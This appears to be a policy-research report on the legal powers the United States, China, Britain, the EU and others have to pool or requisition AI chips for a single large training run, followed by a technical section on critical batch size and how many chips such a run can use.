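American competition law can allow some kinds of pooling. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main law on agreements between competitors, forbids unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn price-fixing outright, but normally weigh the benefits and harms of a genuine joint venture. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act confirms this approach for joint research and production. It also limits damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount, if the partners notify the government in time.

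The simplest legal form is for one developer to rent chips separately from several competitors. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that direct rivals can do this within weeks. Competitors could also form a joint venture to train one shared model while still competing in everything else, and they would have a reasonable legal defense if none of them could afford the run alone.

A pool large enough for the reference run might require its members to stop training their own models for months. Opponents could call this an agreement to stop competing on innovation, especially if the members also agreed on when to release the model or what to charge for it. A full merger of the leading laboratories would be even harder to defend, because the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. European law has similar rules and its own merger review.

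Companies could defend a broad pool against antitrust claims more easily if the government sponsored it. The Defense Production Act gives participants in approved voluntary agreements a defense against such claims if they stay within the agreement's terms.

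## Taking the machines by law in the United States

No American statute now in force gives the President a general power to take private computers. Congress granted such a power in 1950 and let it lapse three years later. The main power that remains is to make companies serve the government before their other customers. For a training run, this could be nearly as useful as a seizure, because the companies that already operate the chips would keep operating them.

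### Rated orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act of 1950 early in the Korean War to steer industry toward military needs. Title I lets the President require private companies to accept contracts that the President considers necessary for national defense, and to perform them before any others. It also lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as national defense requires.

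An order under the first power is called a rated order. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) reports that the Defense Department alone uses Title I more than 300,000 times a year, and suggests that the government could also use Title I to get priority access to cloud computing in a crisis.

Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company must normally accept a rated order and postpone unrated work if it cannot do both. Ratings come in two grades, DO and DX, and DX orders take priority over DO orders. The company may not charge more than it charges other customers for comparable work. It normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but in an emergency the government can demand an answer within hours.

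A company may refuse an order if the customer rejects its usual terms or if the company does not supply the item or service. It may also refuse if it produces the item only for its own use and has sold none in the past two years. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX all sell computing time, so they would find it hard to refuse an order for more of it. The own-use exception could protect chips that their owner has never rented out, such as those that run a social network's recommender systems.

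The government could have a contractor run the project, because a contractor with a rated contract passes the rating on to its suppliers. The Pentagon could sign one rated contract with an AI developer for the finished model, and the developer could then place rated orders with every cloud company whose chips it needed.

Under Title I, the President may control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without significant disruption and hardship in that market. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) both treat these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only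 for controlling general distribution. A few rated orders for cloud time would probably not need them. The reference run would take about a third of all US-controlled chips, which looks much more like controlling the market, so a careful administration would make the findings anyway.

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that earns billions, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to enforce the order.

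### Why an order differs from a seizure

Under a rated order, the cloud company keeps its building, chips and staff, and the government receives machine time. Under a seizure, the government would take possession of the site and need its own operators, or the cooperation of the existing ones, to run it. Title I does not cover employment contracts, so the President cannot use it to make engineers stay.

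The disadvantage of an order is that it secures only what the company sells. A right to cloud time does not include a laboratory's training code, model parameters or researchers. It also does not require a rival developer to stop working on its own models, although it may take away the chips the rival rents.

The second power in Title I, allocation, goes further. Under Commerce's rules, the government can order a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, order it to take or stop some action, or cap how much of a resource anyone may devote to a given use. An administration could try to combine these orders, for example by capping the chips each company may use for recommender systems and reserving the rest for the run.

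Under the rules, allocation is a last resort, to be used when rated orders cannot meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption. Baker likewise thinks it suits an emergency, such as a war or an AI breakthrough that gives another country a decisive security advantage. It is hard to predict how far a court would let the President use this power. Baker found surprisingly little litigation over the Act, and most of the leading cases date from the 1950s.

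The closest recent activity concerns energy. The Interior Department's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a rule due for publication on December 4, 2026, sets procedures for rated and allocation orders that the Energy Department already had. These powers could help a consolidator get fuel or electrical equipment to a data center, but authority over computing services lies mainly with the Commerce Department.

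### An expiry date days away

Most of the Act's powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, and Congress has recently renewed them for short periods. The powers lapsed at the end of September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that Congress restored them in November through January 30, 2026, and the report's 2026 update records a further extension to September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text for the next stopgap spending law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11, 2026. The President signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

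Another renewal is likely, since Congress has renewed the Act more than 50 times, but a gap is possible. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts two gaps in the last 40 years, one lasting from October 1990 to August 1991. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. An administration that expected to need computing power quickly could therefore sign rated standing contracts with cloud companies in advance.

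A longer renewal might come with new limits. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to September 2031. The bill would allow Title I orders only in response to a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would slow a President very little, since a President can declare a national emergency by proclamation.

Two provisions of the Defense Production Act that would be useful to a consolidator do not expire. Section 707 protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, and section 708 provides an antitrust defense for voluntary agreements. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a senior Pentagon official, Michael Cadenazzi, described wanting to use such agreements so that companies could "communicate and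 work together, essentially collude" on supply problems. He was talking about the defense supply chain, but the same procedure could cover a pool of AI chips whose owners were willing to join.

### The lapsed requisition power and its substitutes

Title II of the original Act came closest to the popular idea of the government commandeering data centers. It allowed the President to requisition equipment and materials, taking them or their use with compensation, when the need was urgent and other means had failed. In 1951 Congress added a power to condemn property. It let the whole title expire on June 30, 1953, and formally repealed it in 2009. The plan in AI 2027 to take trailing companies' data centers under the Act would therefore have to rely on Title I or a new law.

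Several other statutes still permit some kind of seizure, but they fit AI chips poorly.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. The President can take immediate possession of a company's plant and operate it, paying a fair rent, but only if the company refuses or fails to fill the order. To seize a data center this way, the government would have to argue that it produces articles or materials, perhaps by counting a trained model as one. Congress would also need to have authorized that model for military use alone. A related law for actual or imminent war covers plants that can make arms or other necessary military supplies, but it is also unclear whether computing counts under that law.

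Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the President take control of facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, with compensation to the owners. The long-distance fiber that links data centers fits this description. The computers at each end are harder to include, because they mainly do arithmetic. A consolidator who had obtained the chips some other way might use this power to get network capacity.

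**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA)** is the law behind most American sanctions. It allows the President to freeze property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A freeze would stop the owner from using the chips, but it would not give them to the government. In 2001 Congress added a clause that allows confiscation, but only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. The clause covers only foreign persons, organizations or countries that the President determines planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack, so it excludes American cloud companies.

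The Supreme Court has also read this statute narrowly, holding six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) that the power to regulate imports in an emergency does not include a power to impose tariffs. The Court would probably be just as skeptical of a President who claimed that a general phrase in an old emergency law covered the seizure of data centers.

### What the steel case rules out

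A President might claim an inherent power to act in an emergency instead of relying on a statute. Harry Truman tried this on April 8, 1952, when he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power.

Title II was still in force at the time. Truman's lawyers argued that its procedures were too slow for the crisis, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to bypass them. A president would have a weaker case today, because Congress has since withdrawn the power. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its lowest when the President acts against the will of Congress. A court could easily conclude from the end of Title II that Congress does not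 want the President to have this power.

*Youngstown* also gives an idea of how long litigation might take. The case went from seizure to final judgment in 55 days, and the government held the mills for nearly all that time. A 100-day training run begun on the day of the seizure would have been just over half finished when the Court stopped it. The developer could keep the partly trained model, but it would have to find other chips to finish training.

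Rated orders should fare better in court because Congress has authorized them. Judges seldom block an authorized taking for a public purpose if the owner can sue for payment afterwards, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies are more likely to dispute whether Title I covers an order that takes most of what they sell.

### What the government would owe, and to whom

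The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. For a temporary taking, courts generally start from the market rent. At October 2026 prices, the rent for the reference run's chips is about $61 billion.

The actual bill could be higher. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army took part of a warehouse for a year when the company's lease had several years left. The Supreme Court held that compensation should be based on what a short-term occupier would pay, taking account of the cost of moving out, rather than on a share of the cheaper long-term rent. The same rule would raise the bill for AI chips because short-term compute rents at a premium. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Army took over a laundry for several years, and the Court held that the owner could also recover for the loss of its customer base.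 A developer that lost its customers during a 100-day requisition would cite that case.

Under a rated order, the government would pay the contract price, and federal officials generally may not sign contracts that Congress has not funded. The Defense Production Act Fund cannot carry over more than $750 million from year to year. At $2.74 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 114,000 H100e for 100 days, just over 1% of what the reference run needs. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, half the reference run's rent, but much of the request is for chemicals, minerals and munitions. The current stopgap law also forbids using defense funds to start new production. A run of this size would therefore need new money from Congress even if the President already had all the necessary legal powers.

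Customers who lose their machines are in a worse position than the owners. Section 707 would normally protect a cloud company that broke its contracts to obey a rated order, even if a court later found the order invalid. For example, an airline sued McDonnell Douglas in the 1970s over jets that arrived late because the manufacturer had put Vietnam War orders first. The airline won, but an appeals court overturned the decision and ordered a new trial.

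Suing the government may not help either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a firm lost a valuable contract for steel when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's output. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed the firm nothing. A customer that leases a whole site might do better, because courts treat a lease of specific property as itself property. Anthropic's position at Colossus 1 may be closer to such a lease than to an ordinary cloud account.

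An order for machine time gives the government no right to read the data that earlier customers left on the machines. Cloud companies would have to move or erase that data before handing over the servers, and customers with large datasets might need weeks to find other storage.

### How the government used the Act in 2026

The government came closest to using the Act against an AI company in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to compel the company, or to declare it a risk to the military supply chain, if it did not agree by February 27.

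Anthropic did not agree, and the Pentagon chose the second course. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation. The lawsuits concerned the supply-chain label and the ban, so no court had to decide what Title I can require of an AI developer.

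An order for chips would be easier to defend legally than the one the Pentagon threatened. A company may refuse a rated order for a product it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that Claude without its restrictions was such a product. A cloud company could not make that argument about GPUs it already rents out. The episode also suggests that a firm may resist even when the government threatens to use the Act, and that officials may then prefer a penalty they can impose without testing Title I in court.

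Elsewhere the administration has used the Act mostly to spend money. In April 2026 Trump issued determinations that energy infrastructure, including natural gas capacity and the electrical grid, was essential to national defense. He issued them under Title III, which covers purchases, loans and subsidies, and did not use them to requisition anything. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the resulting funding, which includes up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $50 million for transmission lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. In June Trump also invoked the Act over constraints on munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

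These cases show that a President can easily declare an industry essential to national defense. They provide little evidence about whether the government could take over a large share of that industry's capacity, because the energy program has only $1 billion to spend and pays companies to do things they already wanted to do.

### The case for a public cloud

Dodge proposes a more modest use of the Act, in which the government would buy GPUs and build its own cloud. The main reason is that a few companies control both the chips and the cloud services AI depends on. A public alternative would add competition, make the supply more resilient, and give researchers computing power for public purposes.

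Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the President buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for government use, and Dodge argues that GPUs qualify as either. Purchases above $50 million normally need approval from Congress, but the President can waive this in a national emergency or to prevent a shortfall that would severely impair national defense. Title I would then put the government's order ahead of other buyers' orders.

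This plan takes chips from the production line rather than from running data centers, so it avoids most of the problems with customers and takings. However, Dodge expected the money in the Fund to buy only thousands of H100s, and the reference run needs the equivalent of more than 9 million. With enough money, the same method could supply many more chips, since the industry probably now ships about that many in a quarter. The government would then have to wait for buildings and power to run them, which is the delay that consolidation is meant to avoid.

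Dodge acknowledges that government purchases of scarce chips could displace important private uses. The case for a priority order also depended on the GPU shortage of 2023 and 2024. Reports of unsold Nvidia servers in late 2026 would make it harder for a President to show that the chips are scarce.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects more broadly that the Act has drifted too far from its purpose. He argues that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defense to subsidize favored industries. The energy spending partly supports this, because officials announced several of the projects alongside Republican candidates in contested races weeks before the November election. An order that moved millions of chips to one chosen developer would be a far larger favor than those subsidies.

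### A timetable for an emergency order

The fastest lawful route combines a rated contract with one developer, rated orders to the main cloud companies, and allocation orders for whatever is still missing. The estimates below assume that Congress has renewed the Act and provided the money, and that the cloud companies mostly cooperate.

| Time from the decision | Step |
|---|---|
| Beforehand, 1–3 months | Officials survey the companies to learn which chips are where, choose a developer and draft the contracts |
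| Days 1–3 | The President makes the findings and gives the project the top rating |
| Days 3–7 | The Pentagon signs the main contract, and the developer sends rated orders to the cloud companies |
| Weeks 1–3 | Companies accept, propose later dates or refuse, and the first lawsuits begin |
| Weeks 2–8 | Companies move customers and data off the machines and hand over the first large sites |
| Weeks 6–12 | Allocation orders reach capacity that rated orders missed, while appeals courts hear the main challenges |
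| Months 3–6 | The developer has most of the 10 million H100e, if the courts have not intervened |

The survey could save more time than any other step. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand the information, with subpoenas if necessary. President Biden issued an order in 2023 that used the Act to require reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

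The handover times are guesses based on the eight-week Colossus transfer. The government could run many such transfers at once, but most would involve machines already in use and unhappy customers. It might control 1 million H100e after one month and 5 million after three.

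## Legal powers in other countries and over chips abroad

China and France have a general power to requisition computers in an emergency, which American law now lacks. British ministers could create such a power by regulation. All three countries have far fewer chips than the United States. Many chips are also in one country while their owner or user is from another, so no single government controls everything needed to run them.

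### China's mobilization law

The *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) gave the state a power to requisition civilian property. A revised version took effect on October 1, 2026. Under the official text, in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress can decide on a full or partial mobilization when a threat arises to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests". If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act without waiting for its decision and report to it at the same time.

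These formal steps would hardly slow the Communist Party's leaders, who control all three bodies. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that the revision in effect removes state institutions from the decision. OSW sees no sign that Beijing revised the law because it plans to attack soon.

The law's reference to development interests is new. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, considers the term vague enough to cover foreign sanctions and export controls, so a further American cut in chip supplies might justify a mobilization. In *让安全与发展实现双向赋能*, an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, the National Defense University scholar Zhang (2026) lists computing power among the new resources for mobilization. The Institute for the Study of War's *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026) suggests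 that Beijing could use the law to mobilize civilian AI companies, even without a war.

Data centers easily fit the definition of civilian resources in the April draft of the revision, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026). The definition covers facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. The government can take such resources once it has ordered a mobilization and its own reserves cannot meet the need in time. Ziniu News's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), which reports local officials' explanation of the adopted law, gives the same condition. The exemptions it describes protect household necessities, homes and welfare institutions, but not computers. Kwiatkowski points out that foreign-owned companies are not exempt either.

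The 2010 law allowed only requisition, or temporary use. The revision adds expropriation, under which the state keeps the property. It also promises "fair and reasonable" compensation, which according to Ziniu News covers damaged or lost property and direct economic losses. A cloud company could therefore probably claim for broken servers, but would have more trouble claiming for customers it lost permanently.

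Under the draft, only the armed forces, the armed police and the militia could ask for a requisition, and local governments would carry it out. A private laboratory would therefore need the military as its sponsor. If a company refused, officials could force it to comply and fine it.

Two other parts of the law may be more useful for a training run than requisition. Once a mobilization begins, companies that supply energy, equipment, technology, data or software for military research and production must supply those projects first. This requirement resembles an American rated order, although the law does not mention computing time. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* also concludes that the law treats AI models as assets the state can mobilize.

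The state can also call up people. The draft made most men aged 18 to 60 and most women aged 18 to 55 liable for "defense service", with no age limit for specialists. Unlike an American president using Title I, Chinese officials could therefore try to keep engineers at work if they treated the training run as support for military operations.

The Chinese government can prepare in peacetime by finding out who has which chips. The revised National Defense Mobilization Law requires companies to answer surveys of resources for mobilization accurately and on time, though owners of smuggled chips have a reason to lie. A law professor quoted in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (Tong, 2026) says these surveys are the way to know what the state can draw on.

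Broad powers do not guarantee a quick result. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites an estimate by Chinese researchers that the country's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs. A Beijing think tank blamed the shortfall mainly on the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. China makes about 70% of the world's drones, so it starts from a much stronger position in drones than in AI chips.

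### Pooling in China without a mobilization

The Chinese government might get many of the chips without using its legal powers. Three state-owned telecom companies run large cloud businesses, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in subsidiaries of private technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. In September 2025, regulators reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. With that much influence over companies, the government could probably also persuade them to lend some of their chips.

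China is also building a national computing network. A program begun in 2022, usually called "East Data, West Computing", concentrates data centers in eight regional hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power. In 2025 the industry ministry set a goal of connecting the country's public computing centers under common standards by 2028. The current five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data.

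The network's main purpose is to let customers find and rent spare capacity, and most of their jobs fit inside one center. The network would give a consolidator a useful inventory and a common way to submit work. Joining the centers into one training run would take much faster links and software that works across several makes of chip.

### Britain

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the King, on ministers' advice, make emergency regulations. A senior minister can make them alone if going through the King would cause serious delay. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The regulations can allow property to be requisitioned or confiscated "with or without compensation".

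Owners would probably receive some compensation despite that phrase, because the regulations must comply with the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. That right allows a state to take property without payment only in exceptional circumstances.

Each measure must also be urgent, proportionate and aimed at the emergency. Ministers could perhaps justify training a model to stop a continuing cyberattack on the power grid, but they would struggle to justify training one to keep Britain ahead in AI. Regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if either House of Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new ones, but a 100-day run would need four sets in a row. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

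In a war, ministers might rely instead on the royal prerogative, the Crown's remaining power to act without a statute. They requisitioned merchant ships under it in 1982 for the Falklands War. Either way, there would be few chips to requisition. Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100.

### The European Union and France

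The European Union has rules on priority orders but no power to requisition a data center. Under the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, the Council of national governments can declare an emergency when a crisis severely disrupts the single market. The European Commission can then ask companies to prioritize orders for certain goods. A company may decline if it gives reasons, but once it accepts, it must fill the order before its other contracts.

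This procedure suits masks or machine parts better than computing time, and it excludes semiconductors. The Chips Act of 2023 lets the Commission require some chip factories to fill priority orders at a fair price during a supply crisis. Such orders could help someone buying new chips, but not someone consolidating existing ones. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the stronger powers are in national law.

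France has some of the strongest of these powers. Since a 2023 reform, its Defense Code has let the Council of Ministers requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter certain threats. These include present or foreseeable threats to the population, French territory, the institutions of the Republic or activities essential to national life, as well as threats that trigger France's international defense commitments. In urgent cases, the Prime Minister can order a requisition to protect national defense without the Council.

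The French power covers services and people, so the government could order a cloud company to supply machine time using its existing staff. The state owes compensation for material, direct and certain losses, which largely excludes claims for future profits.

France could use this power on American-owned data centers within its borders as well as on French ones. The main limit is the number of chips there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the whole EU's share of high-performance AI compute at less than 5% in 2025, and France has only part of that.

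### American clusters in Malaysia and the Gulf

A government can normally use force only on its own territory, but it can give its companies orders about what they do abroad. If an American company has a cluster in Malaysia, the Malaysian government can therefore use force to take control of it, while the US government can order the company to change how it is used.

Malaysia controls the building, the power supply and the network connections. Its constitution requires adequate compensation for compulsory acquisition or use of property, although emergency laws can override that protection. In 2021, a pandemic emergency ordinance let the authorities take temporary possession of land, buildings and movable property. A similar ordinance could cover servers. However, the American company could lock its management software and withdraw technical support, and the government would then have to rebuild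 much of the system before it could train anything.

The US government can put pressure on the parent company, which can assign the cluster to a new job remotely from the United States. It is unclear whether a rated order would legally cover chips that a foreign subsidiary holds, but this would not matter if the parent were willing. The host government might not notice the change, but if it did and objected, it could cut the power.

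Shipping the chips home would be slower. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports or transships American AI chips.

American control over a data center abroad is weaker when its owner is also foreign. At Stargate UAE, the US government could tell OpenAI what to run, but it has no direct authority over G42, the Emirati owner. The Emirati constitution allows the state to take private property for the public benefit if it pays just compensation. Contracts also cannot remove the risk of a military attack on the site, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues note Iran's military has publicly threatened.

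Cooperation between allies could solve some of these problems. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with Britain and more than a dozen other countries, under which each side asks its companies to give priority to the other's defense orders. These arrangements depend on goodwill, which a government is least likely to show when its own companies need the same chips.

### Export licenses and remote access

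The United States has more influence over foreign-owned chips through its export controls, which continue to apply after a sale. These controls cover Nvidia's advanced chips even though a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and they can restrict resale, transfer and use. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 90,000 H100e, on conditions that included security and reporting requirements.

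The United States could require foreign chip owners to contribute a share of their computing time as a condition of the next export license. This would work best on countries that expect to keep buying chips, as the Gulf states do. An export license can forbid a use or attach conditions to a sale, but it does not give the United States control of the chips. An owner who refused to comply could keep running the installed chips, at least until they needed spare parts or new software.

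For years these controls left a large gap, because using a chip remotely generally did not count as exporting it. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and train models there without bringing any hardware into China. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. Advanced AI chips now need a license if they are in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

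The rule makes it harder for China to consolidate its compute. The Chinese government can still order a Chinese company to devote its rented foreign chips to a national project, but the data center may now need the American government's permission to serve that company. A cautious Chinese planner would count only the chips inside China. The rule may also free some capacity in Southeast Asia for other renters, although it gives the American government no right to use that capacity.

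### How much each government could compel

The table applies the shares of the world's chips at the end of 2025 to the estimated 40 million H100e operating in December 2026. The last column shows how long the reference run would take if every chip worked on it at 30% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. An actual run would take longer, since no government would get every chip.

| Government and chips | Share of world stock | Operating H100e | Time for the reference run |
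|---|---|---|---|
| United States, chips on its own soil | 60–75% | 24–30 million | 31–39 days |
| United States, adding American companies' chips abroad if the hosts agree | 75–85% | 30–34 million | 27–31 days |
| China, chips on its own soil | 5–10% | 2–4 million | 8–15 months |
| All 27 EU governments together | under 5% | under 2 million | over 15 months |

The lower figure for the United States allows for companies, such as Meta, that might refuse a rated order under the own-use exception. The lower figure for China leaves out smuggled chips that officials may not find.

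The remaining countries, including Britain, Malaysia and the Gulf states, together host 10% to 15% of the stock, though none is likely to host more than a few percent. Some of those chips belong to American companies, so they also appear in the table's second row.

No government can legally commandeer all the world's AI chips, because China and the United States each have chips outside the other's legal reach. An American-led coalition of every country except China would get only about 90% of the stock. This hardly matters for the reference run, since the United States has about three times the necessary chips within its borders. China would need most of a year to finish the run even with every chip in the country, and no European government could finish it in a useful time on domestic chips alone.

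## How many chips one run can use: batch size and delay

The United States has about three times as many chips as the reference run needs, but a developer cannot always speed up a run by adding chips. Training steps must happen in order, because each step starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Within a step, the model's layers also run in order, because each layer needs the previous layer's output. More chips can share the work within a step or a layer, but they cannot start the next one early.

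The length of a training run is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A developer with more chips can process more text in each step (a larger batch) and so take fewer steps, or split the same text among more chips to make each step shorter. Larger batches stop helping when the extra text adds little to the gradient, and splitting the text further stops helping when the chips spend more time moving data than calculating.

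### Why larger batches stop helping

The gradient from one batch estimates the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could learn from. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, as a small opinion poll does. Once the batch is large enough for the estimate to be nearly exact, doubling it doubles the computation and hardly changes the estimate.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this idea into a formula. Let G be the true gradient, H the curvature of the loss (the prediction error that training reduces), and Σ the variation in the gradient from one example to another. A batch of B examples gives an estimate that equals G on average and has variance Σ/B. A step of size ε along this estimate changes the expected loss by about

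−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise in the gradient makes worse. Choosing the best ε gives the largest expected gain from one step:

gain per step = ΔLmax / (1 + noise scale / B)

ΔLmax is the gain from an exact gradient, |G|⁴/(2GᵀHG). The noise scale is tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), the noise in a single example relative to the strength of the gradient. A batch one-tenth of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum gain, and doubling that batch nearly doubles the gain, to 17%. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%. At ten times the noise scale the gain is 91%, and doubling the batch raises it only to 95%.

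Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between steps and data:

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / B)

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / critical batch size)

The critical batch size is the minimum number of tokens divided by the minimum number of steps, and should roughly equal the noise scale averaged over the run. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of both steps and tokens.

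The derivation covers only one training step, approximates the loss by a quadratic curve and assumes an ideal step size. McCandlish and colleagues tested it on image models, a language model, Atari games and the video game Dota 2. The noise scale usually predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten, across tasks whose critical sizes ranged from 20 images to millions of game observations. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during training, and depended little on model size among models with the same loss. Their language model was small and of an older design, so its critical batch size is a poor guide to those of today's models.

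### Competing rules for the critical batch size

No one has published measurements of the critical batch size at anything near the scale of the reference run, so estimates rely on extrapolation. The most cautious rule comes from *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), which assumes that the critical batch size grows as compute^(1/6), starting from GPT-3's batch size of about 4 million tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that the noise scale should rise as the avoidable part of the loss falls, and combine this with an existing estimate of how quickly that part falls with compute. They did not fit the rule to batch-size experiments.

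DeepSeek's researchers fitted a rule in 2024 in which batch size grows faster, as compute^0.33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat it as an optimistic rule for the critical batch size. But Bergsma, Dey and colleagues point out in *Power Lines* (2025) that it describes the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and amount of data. A developer in a hurry might choose a larger batch and accept needing more data.

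Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 language models and found that the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens, not on compute or model size as such. Their formula, in sequences of 2,048 tokens, is

critical batch size = 0.0471 × tokens^0.462

This is close to the square root of the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues found an exponent of 0.47 in 2024 with different data and training methods, which makes the rule more credible. But Bergsma and colleagues' largest models had 3.3 billion parameters, and their longest run used about 550 billion tokens. The reference run uses about 3,600 times as many tokens. If the true exponent above 100 billion tokens were 0.05 higher or lower, the estimate for the reference run would change by a factor of about 1.6.

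More recently, Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, reanalyzed a public collection of about 3,000 training runs, totaling nearly a million GPU-hours, and found that the optimal batch size grows as tokens^0.566. His model is also consistent with the earlier finding that the critical batch size depends mainly on data. The table applies each rule to the reference run.

| Rule | What it estimates | Basis | Batch for the reference run |
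|---|---|---|---|
| Compute^(1/6) | Critical size | Theory, starting from GPT-3 | 31 million tokens, or 130 million with an allowance for mixtures of experts |
| Compute^0.33 | Optimal size | DeepSeek's small training runs | 700 million |
| Tokens^0.462 | Critical size | Runs of up to about 550 billion tokens | 1.1 billion |
| Tokens^0.47 | Size that needs 20% more data than the minimum | A 302-million-parameter model | 360 million |
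| Tokens^0.566 | Optimal size | Public collection of about 3,000 runs | 300 million |

The fitted exponents are less certain than they look. When Schaipp fitted the optimal batch size directly and left out the runs with the most data, the exponent fell from 0.584 to 0.468. For the reference run, this reduces the estimate from about 400 million tokens to 90 million. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the shortage of research on optimal batch sizes to the cost of the experiments.

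### Optimizers that tolerate larger batches

An optimizer is the method that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Most of these measurements used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. Schaipp notes evidence that a newer optimizer, Muon, allows larger batches, but he did not test how it would change his formula.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports training on 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss changed by at most 0.004 across these batch sizes. The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens for this much data, so the largest batch should need about 40% more data than the smallest to reach the same loss. A difference of 0.004 in loss probably corresponds to only a few percent more data, so this training method seems to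 allow larger batches than the formula predicts.

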